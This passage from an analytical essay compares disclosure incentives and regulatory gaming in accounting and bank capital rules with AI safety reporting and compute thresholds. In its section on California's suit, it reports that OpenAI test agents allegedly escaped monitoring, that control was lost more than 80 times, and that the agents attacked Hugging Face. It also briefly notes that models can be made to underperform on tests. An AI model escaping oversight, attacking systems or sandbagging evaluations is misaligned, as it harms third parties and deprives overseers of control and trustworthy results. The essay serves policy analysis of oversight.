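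Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this reasoning breaks down if disclosure is costly, for instance because it helps competitors. Let the cost be worth c points. Developers with scores below some level x stay silent and average x ÷ 2. A developer exactly at x gains equally from either choice, so

x − c = x ÷ 2, which gives x = 2c

If disclosure sets a developer back 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent. At 30 points, everyone below 60 does, including some that are safer than average. Disclosure does set AI developers back, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses can help attackers as well as rivals.

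The developer may also have no result to publish, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Customers can't tell developers that never ran the test from those hiding a bad score. If half of the developers in the example never ran it, the rest will hide any score below about 41. A company that suspects a bad result therefore has a reason not to test.

All of this assumes that others can check a published score. If they can't, a developer with a score of 20 can claim 90, and readers should ignore the number.

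Not reporting a test result is riskier for a developer that answers to both investors and regulators. An investor may take a missing result on a hacking test as a sign that the model is weak, while a regulator may take it as a sign that the model is dangerous.

### Paying tax on invented profits

Companies have long wanted to show high profits to shareholders and low profits to the tax authorities. The two figures follow different rules, so a gap between them is often lawful. For example, tax law may let a company deduct the cost of a machine sooner than its accounts do. But a large gap can be a warning about the quality of the reported earnings. Lev and Nissim (2004) recall press reports that the energy company Enron paid negligible income tax before its 2001 bankruptcy while reporting billions of dollars in earnings.

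Some dishonest companies avoided this warning sign by paying the tax. Chicago Booth's *How Much Are Nonexistent Earnings Worth?* summarises a 2004 study of the practice by Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew. They started with 140 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of accounting fraud, and found 27 that had corrected their accounts in connection with allegations made between 1996 and 2002. They compared the income tax in the original accounts with the tax in the corrected ones.

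One of the firms, Material Sciences, overstated its 1996 profit by $5.6 million. It first reported $6 million in income tax and later corrected this to $3.8 million, so it paid about $2.2 million in tax on profit that didn't exist. Together, the 27 firms paid $320 million in tax on about $3.36 billion of false earnings. The researchers put the average at 11 cents per dollar of false earnings.

Erickson explains that if a company reports $100 of fake profit but pays no tax on it, it has to make an accounting entry to show why. An analyst might ask about that entry and uncover the fraud. Paying the tax looks normal, and the tax authority has little reason to investigate a company that pays too much.

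These managers were willing to have their companies pay real tax to impress investors, and they could personally profit by selling shares at the inflated price. At the 35% federal rate of the time, tax on the $3.36 billion would have been nearly $1.2 billion, but the firms paid only about 27% of that. Companies could avoid the rest by, for example, using up old tax losses or classifying the profit as taxable later. The sample includes only firms that were caught and then corrected their accounts, so we can't tell from it how often firms whose fraud went undetected made the same choice.

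An AI developer that has to make the same claims to investors and regulators would probably also favor investors, as long as the regulator's response only costs money. If a company is worth $500 billion and an impressive claim raises that by 0.1%, it gains $500 million, a hundred times the $5 million compliance cost assumed in earlier examples. But if the regulator would halt the company's next release, that could easily cost more than the claim is worth, and the company would do better to satisfy the regulator.

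### False claims about AI

A company that overstates its product may need to spend heavily to keep up the appearance. In Kedia and Philippon's model (*The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting*, 2005), bad managers hire and invest too much so that they look like good ones. The authorities say two AI companies hired people to do work that investors thought the software was doing.

Presto told investors that its voice system for taking drive-through orders had "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that this figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version of Presto's own technology, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. If restaurant staff stepped in on 4 orders out of 100 while remote workers entered all 100, the company could report 96% even though none were automated.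 Some executives recognised the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto had also reported rates of 95% to 99% for a large customer without disclosing that another company's technology had achieved them. It settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The settlement carried no financial penalty (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*).

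Prosecutors make a similar allegation about Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Saniger told investors the app used AI to complete purchases, when its automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines did the work. He allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed the rate and told employees it was a trade secret. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

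The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) covers Nate and several similar cases, which the table lists together with Presto.

| Company | What it told investors or clients | What the authorities found or allege | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI predicted successful companies and trends | It lacked the AI it advertised | Settled in March 2024 for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | It offered expert AI forecasts | It lacked the AI it advertised | Settled in March 2024 for $175,000 |
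| Kubient | Its AI had caught far more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analysed no actual data | Former chief executive pleaded guilty and received a year and a day in prison |
| Presto | Over 95% of orders needed no intervention | Remote workers entered most orders | Settled in January 2025 without a fine |
| Nate | AI completed purchases by itself | Contractors did the work | Founder pleaded not guilty; case pending in June 2026 |
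| iLearningEngines | It had large revenue from AI products | It invented nearly all of its customers and revenue | Two former executives indicted in April 2026 |

Delphia and Global Predictions, like Presto, neither admitted nor denied the findings. The iLearningEngines case is closer to ordinary accounting fraud. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes a ten-count indictment against the company's former chief executive and former finance chief. Information Age reports that prosecutors allege at least 90% of $421 million in revenue was false, but a court has yet to rule on the allegation.

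The number of cases also depends on the government's priorities. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, counted 19 SEC cases about financial reporting and disclosure between the start of the 2025 fiscal year and the change of administration in January 2025, but only seven against public companies or their executives in the rest of the year. These figures cover all industries. Jones Day also warns against reading too much into them because enforcement often dips when an administration changes.

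In all six AI cases, the authorities could compare a fairly specific claim with company records. None involved a leading developer exaggerating a benchmark score. American courts tend to dismiss vague praise as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on. A company that calls its model a new generation of intelligence takes less legal risk than one that claims 95% automation, so enforcement may encourage companies to replace false numbers with vague language.

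### What a system card can leave out

A system card describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. Developers usually publish one with a new model, but in 2025 several were published late or not at all. OpenAI launched its research tool Deep Research on February 2 and published the system card on February 25. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing that first release as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later.

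Publishing safety results late lets a developer advertise its benchmark scores before anyone can read about the risks. But safety tests often take longer than benchmarks, so a rushed company would publish them late even if it had nothing to hide. OpenAI eventually rated Deep Research as medium risk, and its own rules allowed it to release models with that rating, so the delay didn't hide a result that should have stopped the launch.

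In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The launch announcement told software developers that it outperformed GPT-4o across the board. Both statements were accurate, since the model improved on GPT-4o but was weaker than reasoning models OpenAI already had. The company could therefore present it to customers as a major improvement and to people concerned about safety as nothing new.

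Even a system card published on time can be uninformative. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time. Testers who try the task ten times have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, in which case the developer can truthfully report that it found no evidence of the ability. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts to judge how reassuring the result is. A developer can also deliberately make a model underperform on a test.

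Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make biological or similar weapons. By itself, "cannot rule out" could describe a 5% chance or a 95% chance. But Anthropic also published results, including a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it. Regulators can use these results to judge the risk for themselves. Without them, the phrase would mainly protect the developer, who could later cite it whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

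### California's case against OpenAI

System cards reveal little about models a developer is still testing. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over experimental models that had attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards.

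OpenAI had assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. California alleges these assurances were misleading. The state says OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed protections during experiments, and for weeks "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has told the state that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

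The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its technology carried out the July attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

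A victory for California wouldn't necessarily show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which can cover a statement likely to mislead the public even if the company believed it. The words "ignored or missed" are consistent with either explanation. If OpenAI missed the signs, it was overconfident about its monitoring and couldn't have disclosed a failure it didn't know about. California's SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

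The possible penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000. If a court counted a million misled users as separate violations, each would owe $2.5 billion. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state also wants a court order that would change how OpenAI works. That order could matter more to the company than a small fine.

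### Do warnings of danger advertise power?

Critics of AI companies often suspect them of overstating how dangerous their models are. A developer that describes its model as too dangerous to release is also telling investors that the model is extraordinarily powerful.

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared malicious use, and many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. In November, OpenAI released the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This sequence is consistent with either marketing or caution about a new technology that proved less harmful than feared. There is no public evidence that the warning influenced Microsoft.

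The theory that developers' warnings are marketing is most plausible when a warning places no burden on the developer. Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 came with filters that block questions about dangerous weapons. In the company's own research, an earlier version of such filters raised the compute needed to answer users by about 24% and blocked a few harmless questions. A company that only wanted attention could have issued the warning without the filters. But Anthropic may still have benefited commercially, because some business customers will pay for a model from a company known for caution.

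Warnings can also create legal risk. California argues that the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The warnings began before OpenAI sold any products, which makes them harder to explain as sales talk, although the company was already trying to attract funding and staff.

Companies preparing to sell shares have another reason to describe dangers. An investor who loses money can sue over a serious risk the prospectus left out, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. A frightening passage in a prospectus may therefore be there for legal protection, rather than to promote the model's power or admit that it is dangerous.

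A warning about AI in general has a very different effect from an admission of one company's failures. A general warning applies equally to competitors and can make the whole industry look powerful. OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its own agents more than 80 times makes the company look careless, and it gave that number to a state that was already investigating it. When Pusateri described the problem as one that every major lab has identified, he turned a damaging fact about OpenAI into a general statement about AI. Developers speak freely about what AI might do but give far less detail about how their own safeguards have failed. The public record fits this pattern better than it fits the simpler explanation that developers hide danger or advertise it.

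## What happened when bank capital rules relied on risk weights?

Banks have reported to regulators for decades on how risky they are, and how much money their shareholders must put up depends on what they report. Researchers can compare these reports with later losses. Regulators have tried several fixes after banks learned to lower the risk they reported.

### The 8% rule

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, including profits it has kept, rather than from depositors and other lenders. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $8 of capital and $92 of borrowed money can lose $8 before its lenders lose anything. Shareholders often prefer less capital because each dollar they invest then earns more in good years and others bear part of the losses in very bad years.

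In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on a minimum:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount

| $100 of | Risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to a company | 100% | $8 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 |
| Lending to a bank in a rich country | 20% | $1.60 |
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 0% | Nothing |
| Unused credit lines of up to a year | 0% | Nothing |

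Each category had a single weight, so a loan to a strong company needed the same $8 of capital as a loan to a weak one that paid more interest. In a review for the Basel Committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues considered two ways banks could make the rule less effective. One was substitution, in which a bank moves to riskier assets with the same weight. The other was regulatory capital arbitrage, which lowers the capital requirement without a matching fall in risk and is often closer to relabelling.

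David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described the main techniques of arbitrage in 2000. For example, a bank might have $100 of consumer loans that would almost never lose more than $10. If it sold them to a separate company but promised to cover the first $10 of losses, it kept nearly all the risk, and American rules still required $8 of capital. But if the separate company made the loans itself and the bank gave the same promise, the rules treated the promise as an ordinary $10 guarantee, so the bank needed capital of only 8% of $10, or $0.80.

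Jones didn't think all arbitrage was harmful. The 8% capital requirement was too high for very safe loans, and if banks couldn't avoid it, they might have left that lending to companies outside the rules. He expected arbitrage to continue as long as the regulatory measure of risk differed from the actual risk.

### Vehicles that left the risk with the banks

The zero weight on short-term credit lines became important in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studies conduits, companies that banks set up to buy loans and securities. A conduit typically held assets that lasted three to five years. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, which is debt due within about 30 days, and sold new paper to repay the old.

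Investors wanted the bank to guarantee this paper. If the bank promised to repay them whatever happened, it needed as much capital as if it owned the assets, or $8 per $100 of corporate loans. A "liquidity guarantee" promised repayment only if the conduit's assets were not in default. Regulators assumed that this covered a temporary shortage of buyers and not bad loans, so American banks needed no capital for it until 2004 and $0.80 per $100 afterwards. But banks defined default so narrowly that the paper would almost always fall due before the assets counted as in default. Investors could therefore get their money back within weeks of bad news, and the bank would have to buy the assets at full price.

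Acharya and colleagues calculated that holding 8% capital costs a bank 0.4% of the assets a year if shareholders expect to earn 5 percentage points more than lenders (8% × 5%). The few banks that disclosed their income from conduits earned only about 0.1%, so the business would have lost money if they had held full capital.

The researchers also compared 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets did more conduit business backed by liquidity guarantees. There was no such pattern for full guarantees, which saved no capital. Spanish and Portuguese banks, whose regulators required full capital for both kinds of guarantee, set up no conduits.

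The official risk-weighted ratio was a much poorer guide to which banks used conduits. The researchers attribute this to Goodhart's law, because banks used conduits to keep that ratio up while their equity fell relative to their total assets.

Conduits had $1.3 trillion of paper outstanding in July 2007. In August many investors stopped buying it, and by December the total had fallen to $833 billion. Only 2.5% of the paper defaulted, and none of the defaulted paper had a liquidity guarantee. Nobody knows exactly how much the assets lost, but at loss rates of 5–15%, the banks would have lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors only about $2 billion to $5 billion. Citigroup's conduits had been about as large as its core capital.

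### When banks estimate their own risk

The Basel II agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to bring the weights closer to real risk. A bank could use its own models if its supervisor approved. The most important input to the risk-weight formula was the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. With standard values for the other inputs, the formula gives these results for corporate loans.

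| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 49% | $3.96 |
| 0.5% | 70% | $5.57 |
| 1% | 92% | $7.39 |
| 2% | 115% | $9.19 |

Banks no longer had the same reason to prefer weak companies to strong ones. But a bank could now hold $1.82 less capital per $100 lent by estimating a borrower's chance of default at 0.5% instead of 1%, without changing the loan.

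Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) measured the effect in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using Germany's register of large loans. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years these banks also estimated default risk for loans whose capital requirements did not yet depend on the estimates. The researchers could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year when only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

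That bank's estimate was 22–29% lower. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5–17.5%.

The recession alone can't explain the difference. Where capital depended on the estimates, banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8% from 2008 to 2012, but the actual yearly rate was between 2.1% and 3.0%. For the other loans, they predicted 2.6%, and the actual rate was between 1.9% and 2.6%. Banks also charged more interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew about the risk. Using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

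Behn and colleagues found that default estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system. But by 2009, the models had underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The researchers don't accuse the banks of fraud. One possible explanation is that, after the reform, bank staff had less reason to record warning signs they noticed outside a company's accounts.

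The approved models were better than the others at ranking borrowers by their risk of default. But they underestimated the overall level of risk, and capital requirements depend on that level.

### Under-reported trading risk

Banks report a value-at-risk for their trading, which is a loss they should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank that reports $10 million should lose more than that on two or three days a year, and each such day is called an exception. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure but have no more exceptions, so the number of exceptions tests the accuracy of the reported figure, not how much risk the bank takes.

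Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected 497 quarterly observations of 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013 for *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected 0.63. But the average rose from 0.09 in the calm years up to 2006 to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

Volatile markets would produce more exceptions even if every bank reported its risk honestly. The researchers therefore controlled for each bank's usual number of exceptions and for conditions in each quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, that means the bank had under-reported its risk by about 20%.

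A bank that was badly prepared for the crisis might have both lost capital and had a poor model without deliberately under-reporting its risk. To address this, Begley and colleagues used the fact that supervisors become much stricter at the fifth exception in a year, so a bank already past that point has less to lose from another. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer. This fits the incentive, but the first group contains only 24 observations, and a bank with a persistently bad model would also have many exceptions in both periods. Sizova collected a larger data set and also reports evidence of under-reporting.

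### Danielsson's corollary

A risk model can fail even if no bank deliberately biases its estimates. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Danielsson, 2000) proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law that a risk model will stop working once regulators rely on it. The model would fail because market prices depend on what banks do, and the rule changes what they do.

Suppose a bank's value-at-risk may not exceed $10 million. If its model estimates that prices would fall 2% on a very bad day, the bank can hold $500 million of shares. When markets become more volatile and the estimate rises to 4%, it can hold only $250 million and must sell half. If many banks have similar models and limits, they all sell at the same time. Prices fall further, the estimates rise again, and the banks must sell more. The models underestimate this danger because, as in Lucas's critique, they rely on data from before the rule.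 In the 2002 version of the paper, Danielsson warns that regulation based on value-at-risk may in some cases increase risk.

This mechanism is harder to measure than under-reporting, because frightened banks would sell some of their shares in a crisis without any rule.

### Repairs and their side effects

After the crisis, the Basel III agreement added a leverage ratio, which requires core capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. Ignoring differences in what counts as capital, a bank with an average risk weight of 20% needs $1.60 of capital per $100 of exposures under the 8% rule but $3 under the leverage ratio. A bank cannot reduce its required capital by pushing its average risk weight below 37.5%, since 8% of 37.5 is 3.

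But the leverage ratio also requires $3 for $100 of safe government bonds. A bank constrained by this ratio can replace bonds with riskier loans without needing more capital until its average risk weight reaches 37.5%. The ratio also depends on which assets count as the bank's. American banks already faced a leverage test before the crisis, and Acharya and colleagues describe how the banks kept conduits out of it. The banks sold outsiders notes that absorbed a conduit's expected losses, which were only about 0.1% of its assets. Accounting rules then let the banks leave the conduit off their books, though they still bore the risk of larger losses.

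Basel III also limits how much a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the total calculated with the regulator's standard weights. If the standard total is $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion, and its required capital rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. According to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, an older projection was that 24% of banks would be affected by 2028.

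This output floor treats an honest bank with unusually safe loans like one that underestimates its risk. Once the floor applies, neither bank can reduce its required capital by choosing safer borrowers within a standard category. The floor also does not correct moderate underestimates. If a bank's accurate figure were $100 billion and it underestimated this by 17.5%, the upper end of the German result, it would report $82.5 billion and the floor would have no effect.

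Supervisors penalize banks more directly for exceptions, which are days when trading losses exceed the reported value-at-risk. To set capital for trading risk, they multiply the reported figure by 3 if a bank has had no more than four exceptions in a year, and by up to 4 if it has had more. Suppose the correct figure is $100 million, so an honest bank needs $300 million of capital. A bank that reports $80 million needs only $240 million at first. If its gains and losses follow a bell curve, it should have about eight exceptions in a year instead of two or three. The Basel schedule then raises its multiplier to 3.75 and its requirement to $300 million, the same as the honest bank's. This cancels the saving but adds no further penalty, and by then the bank has had a lower requirement for months, possibly when new capital was hardest to raise.

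A harsher penalty would deter more under-reporting, but it would also encourage banks to overstate risk in calm times. The very low number of exceptions before 2007 suggests that some already did. Banks can also weaken the test itself. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks checked their models against profits that included fees and commissions. If a bank with a value-at-risk of $10 million loses $12 million on its positions but earns $3 million in fees, it records a loss of $9 million, which does not count as an exception.

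Supervisors can also examine banks' assets directly. Behn and colleagues report that after the European Central Bank reviewed 25 German banks in 2013, the banks had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on corporate loans. The adjustments tended to be larger at banks that used their own models for more of their lending, although the correlation was only 0.33. When supervisors test banks with a model of their own, the banks have a reason to buy whatever that model rates as safe. If the model omits a risk, many banks may be exposed to it. Supervisors can keep parts of the model secret to prevent this, but that makes the tests somewhat less fair and harder for outsiders to scrutinize.

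### Where adoption stands in 2026

The Basel Committee's standards take effect in a country only when that country adopts them. The agreed starting date for the final Basel III rules was January 2023, with five years to phase in the output floor. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions, but *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that only about a third had fully adopted every revised standard.

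The United States and Britain, two of the largest financial centres, are late in applying the Basel III rules. American regulators proposed a new version of their rules on March 19, 2026, and were still consulting on it when Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* compared it with European practice. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from January 2027, according to *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026), by the European financial think tank Eurofi. Britain's output floor will reach its full level in 2030, 23 years after German banks began using their own models.

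### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers also supply many of the measurements that determine their duties, and the European Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates leaves them some choice in what they report. Given the German evidence, regulators have reason to expect estimates near a threshold to be somewhat too low, even if no developer falsifies anything.

A cruder second measure could limit this, as the output floor does for banks. In the earlier example, 5,000 chips running for 35 days would perform 7.6×10^24 operations at a standard utilisation of 50%. If no developer could report less than 72.5% of the standard figure, the minimum would be 5.5×10^24. A developer that used its chips at 40% of their peak speed could report its true total of 6×10^24, but one that claimed 4×10^24 would have to raise its figure to at least that minimum. The side effect would be the same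 as in banking. A developer that really reached only 30% would have to report more operations than it performed.

A second measure protects against a failure of the first only if it applies on its own, though. A bank must satisfy whichever capital rule is stricter, so lowering one number doesn't help if the other rule still requires more capital. Under the American state AI laws, a developer can avoid the heavier duties by staying below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold, so the revenue test doesn't help if the compute test fails.

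Errors are harder to find in AI risk estimates than in banks' estimates. Behn and colleagues could check estimates against more than 66,000 lending relationships in 2008 alone, and each working day provides a new test of a trading model. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the accidents that worry regulators most should be very rare. Suppose ten developers each estimate their yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, but the true chance for each is 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would still be 60%, compared with 95% if the developers were right, so five such years would reveal little about whether the estimates were accurate. Banks have a milder form of this problem, since conduits also looked safe until August 2007.

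Bank regulators can also express every kind of loss in dollars. AI has no common unit for adding the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon to the risk that it evades its developer's monitoring. A regulator could assign risk weights to AI models but could not later check those weights against a loss figure. AI methods also change much faster than bank lending, so a fix that took as long as the output floor would probably come too late.

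Back-tests could work for AI failures that are common enough to count. Before releasing an agent, a developer could predict that the agent will exceed its instructions once in 10,000 tasks, or about 100 times in a million. If the agent did so 300 times in its first million tasks, the prediction would have been too low. Someone other than the developer would have to decide what counts as a failure, or the developer could hide failures as banks hid trading losses behind fee income.

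## Should AI rules be triggered by a fixed number or by judgment?

Bank regulators use both fixed numbers and judgment. The leverage ratio of 3% is a fixed number, but a supervisor who approves a bank's risk model has to judge whether the model is good enough. Legal scholars call a law with a fixed test, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, a rule. They use the term standard for a law that leaves the decision to somebody's judgment, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed.

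### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compared their costs. Legislators have to work out what a rule should require before anyone acts, so rules cost more to write. Under a standard, officials work this out in each case, so standards cost more to apply. People who want to obey a standard also spend more on legal advice, because they have to predict what an official will decide. In a simple version of the comparison,

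total cost = cost of writing the law + number of cases × cost per case

Suppose a rule for AI models costs $10 million to write and $100,000 per model to apply, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $500,000 per model to apply.

| Models covered before the law is out of date | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $11 million | $7 million |
| 20 | $12 million | $12 million |
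| 100 | $20 million | $52 million |

The rule is much cheaper than the standard if developers release ten models a year and the rule stays useful for a decade. If better algorithms make it outdated after 15 months, it covers only 12 or 13 models, and the standard would have been cheaper. But changing one number costs far less than writing a new law, so the rule is cheaper again if an agency can update it quickly.

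How a fixed number compares with judgment also depends on how alike the cases are. If models differ greatly, regulators writing a rule have to research situations that may never arise. But Kaplow pointed out that a rule needn't be crude. President Biden's executive order, for example, had a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and a separate one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

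There are few frontier developers, so officials can get to know each company, which favours a standard they apply by judgment. But AI changes quickly, which makes a standard less predictable. Early decisions normally guide later ones, but a decision about a model from 2024 may offer little guidance on one from 2026. A rule with a fixed number is predictable from the start. A developer that knows the threshold is 10^25 FLOP can prepare for its duties before training begins, or avoid them by planning to stop just below it, at 9.9×10^24.

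### How the EU combines them

The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold but lets officials depart from it in both directions. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer proves otherwise. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission generally doesn't accept safety measures as an argument, because the model still presents the risk that those measures reduce.

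The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, energy use, benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The part of the law that relies on judgment therefore also includes a fixed number. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

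When an overworked Commission decides slowly, the delay burdens developers above the threshold and benefits those below it. Above the threshold, the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If it accepts those arguments, the duties end only when it informs the developer. A developer below the threshold has no extra duties until the Commission designates its model.

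Comparing a model with the most advanced ones also makes exemptions easier to get over time. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP might have been near the frontier in 2023. By 2026 it would be far behind, and its developer could argue for an exemption even though the model was as dangerous as before.

### Pressure to change the European number

The European Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary. It can do so by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission has said it could change the value or add further thresholds.

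France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

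The Commission's FAQ gives the threshold as 10^25. The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, leaving out confidential information. Neither the FAQ nor the Commission's page on Article 52 gives the number of models covered or names any model that the Commission has designated. Outsiders need that information to judge whether the discretionary parts of the law have any effect.

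Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of following a fixed level of capability. This fits the Act, under which models are compared with the most advanced ones, and it keeps the regulator's workload steady. But a developer's duties would depend on what its competitors build, which it can't know when it plans a training run. If the Commission instead raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have to individually designate frontier models trained with less compute, such as some of Anthropic's.

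A delegated act is quick for legislation but slow compared with AI progress. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by 36% during a three-month objection period and by 59% during a six-month one.

### Should the law cover models or companies?

Bommasani and colleagues divide possible thresholds into four types and give an example of each from another area of law.

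| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | When the figure is known | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of employees | US employers with up to 10 workers keep fewer injury records | Before training | Misses small but influential companies |
| Cost, such as training compute | US factories need permits above a certain tonnage of pollution | Before training | Predicts risk poorly |
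| The model, such as its score on a hacking test | A US limit on lead in children's products | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact, such as its number of users | The EU places extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Developers may not know who uses a downloadable model |

They recommend choosing the type that matches the law's purpose. For instance, a law against misuse should preferably depend on dangerous capabilities, and one that protects startups can depend on company size. They would use compute only as a first filter, if at all. They advise against general measures of company size, because DeepSeek and other small companies can build influential models, and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

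California's SB 53 nevertheless adopted a revenue tier a few months later, though only for companies that have also passed the compute threshold. Revenue shows whether a company can afford the heavier duties, but it is a late and indirect sign of what the company can build. The tier is based on revenue in the previous calendar year. If the law had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been outside the upper tier all year because its 2024 revenue was $386 million, even though in May it released Claude Opus 4 with special safeguards against biological weapons. A well-funded laboratory with no product could stay out of the upper tier for longer.

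California has no equivalent of a delegated act for its threshold. Its Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass any change. This gives elected politicians more control but makes the rules slower to update.

It also matters who decides whether a law applies. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software, but each employer determines whether its software is covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many were exempt. A compute threshold carries the same risk if developers measure their own compute and have to report only when they exceed the threshold.

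Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies by their spending on AI research, which would avoid several problems with counting compute. A company couldn't escape the rules by splitting a product into several models or distilling a small model from a large one, and the rules could cover models that it uses only internally. The number of cases, in Kaplow's terms, would also fall, because officials would assess companies instead of models. Officials without the resources to assess a hundred models a year might be able to assess ten companies.

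A company could lower the research spending it reports by moving research into an affiliate or describing it as product engineering. But the US tax credit for research gives it a reason to classify spending as research. A developer that claimed $3 billion of research for the credit and reported $800 million to an AI regulator would have to explain the gap, although the two definitions of research might legitimately differ.

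### When developers are their own judges

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Most of the thresholds are qualitative, such as whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether they have crossed one, and it can later change the text.

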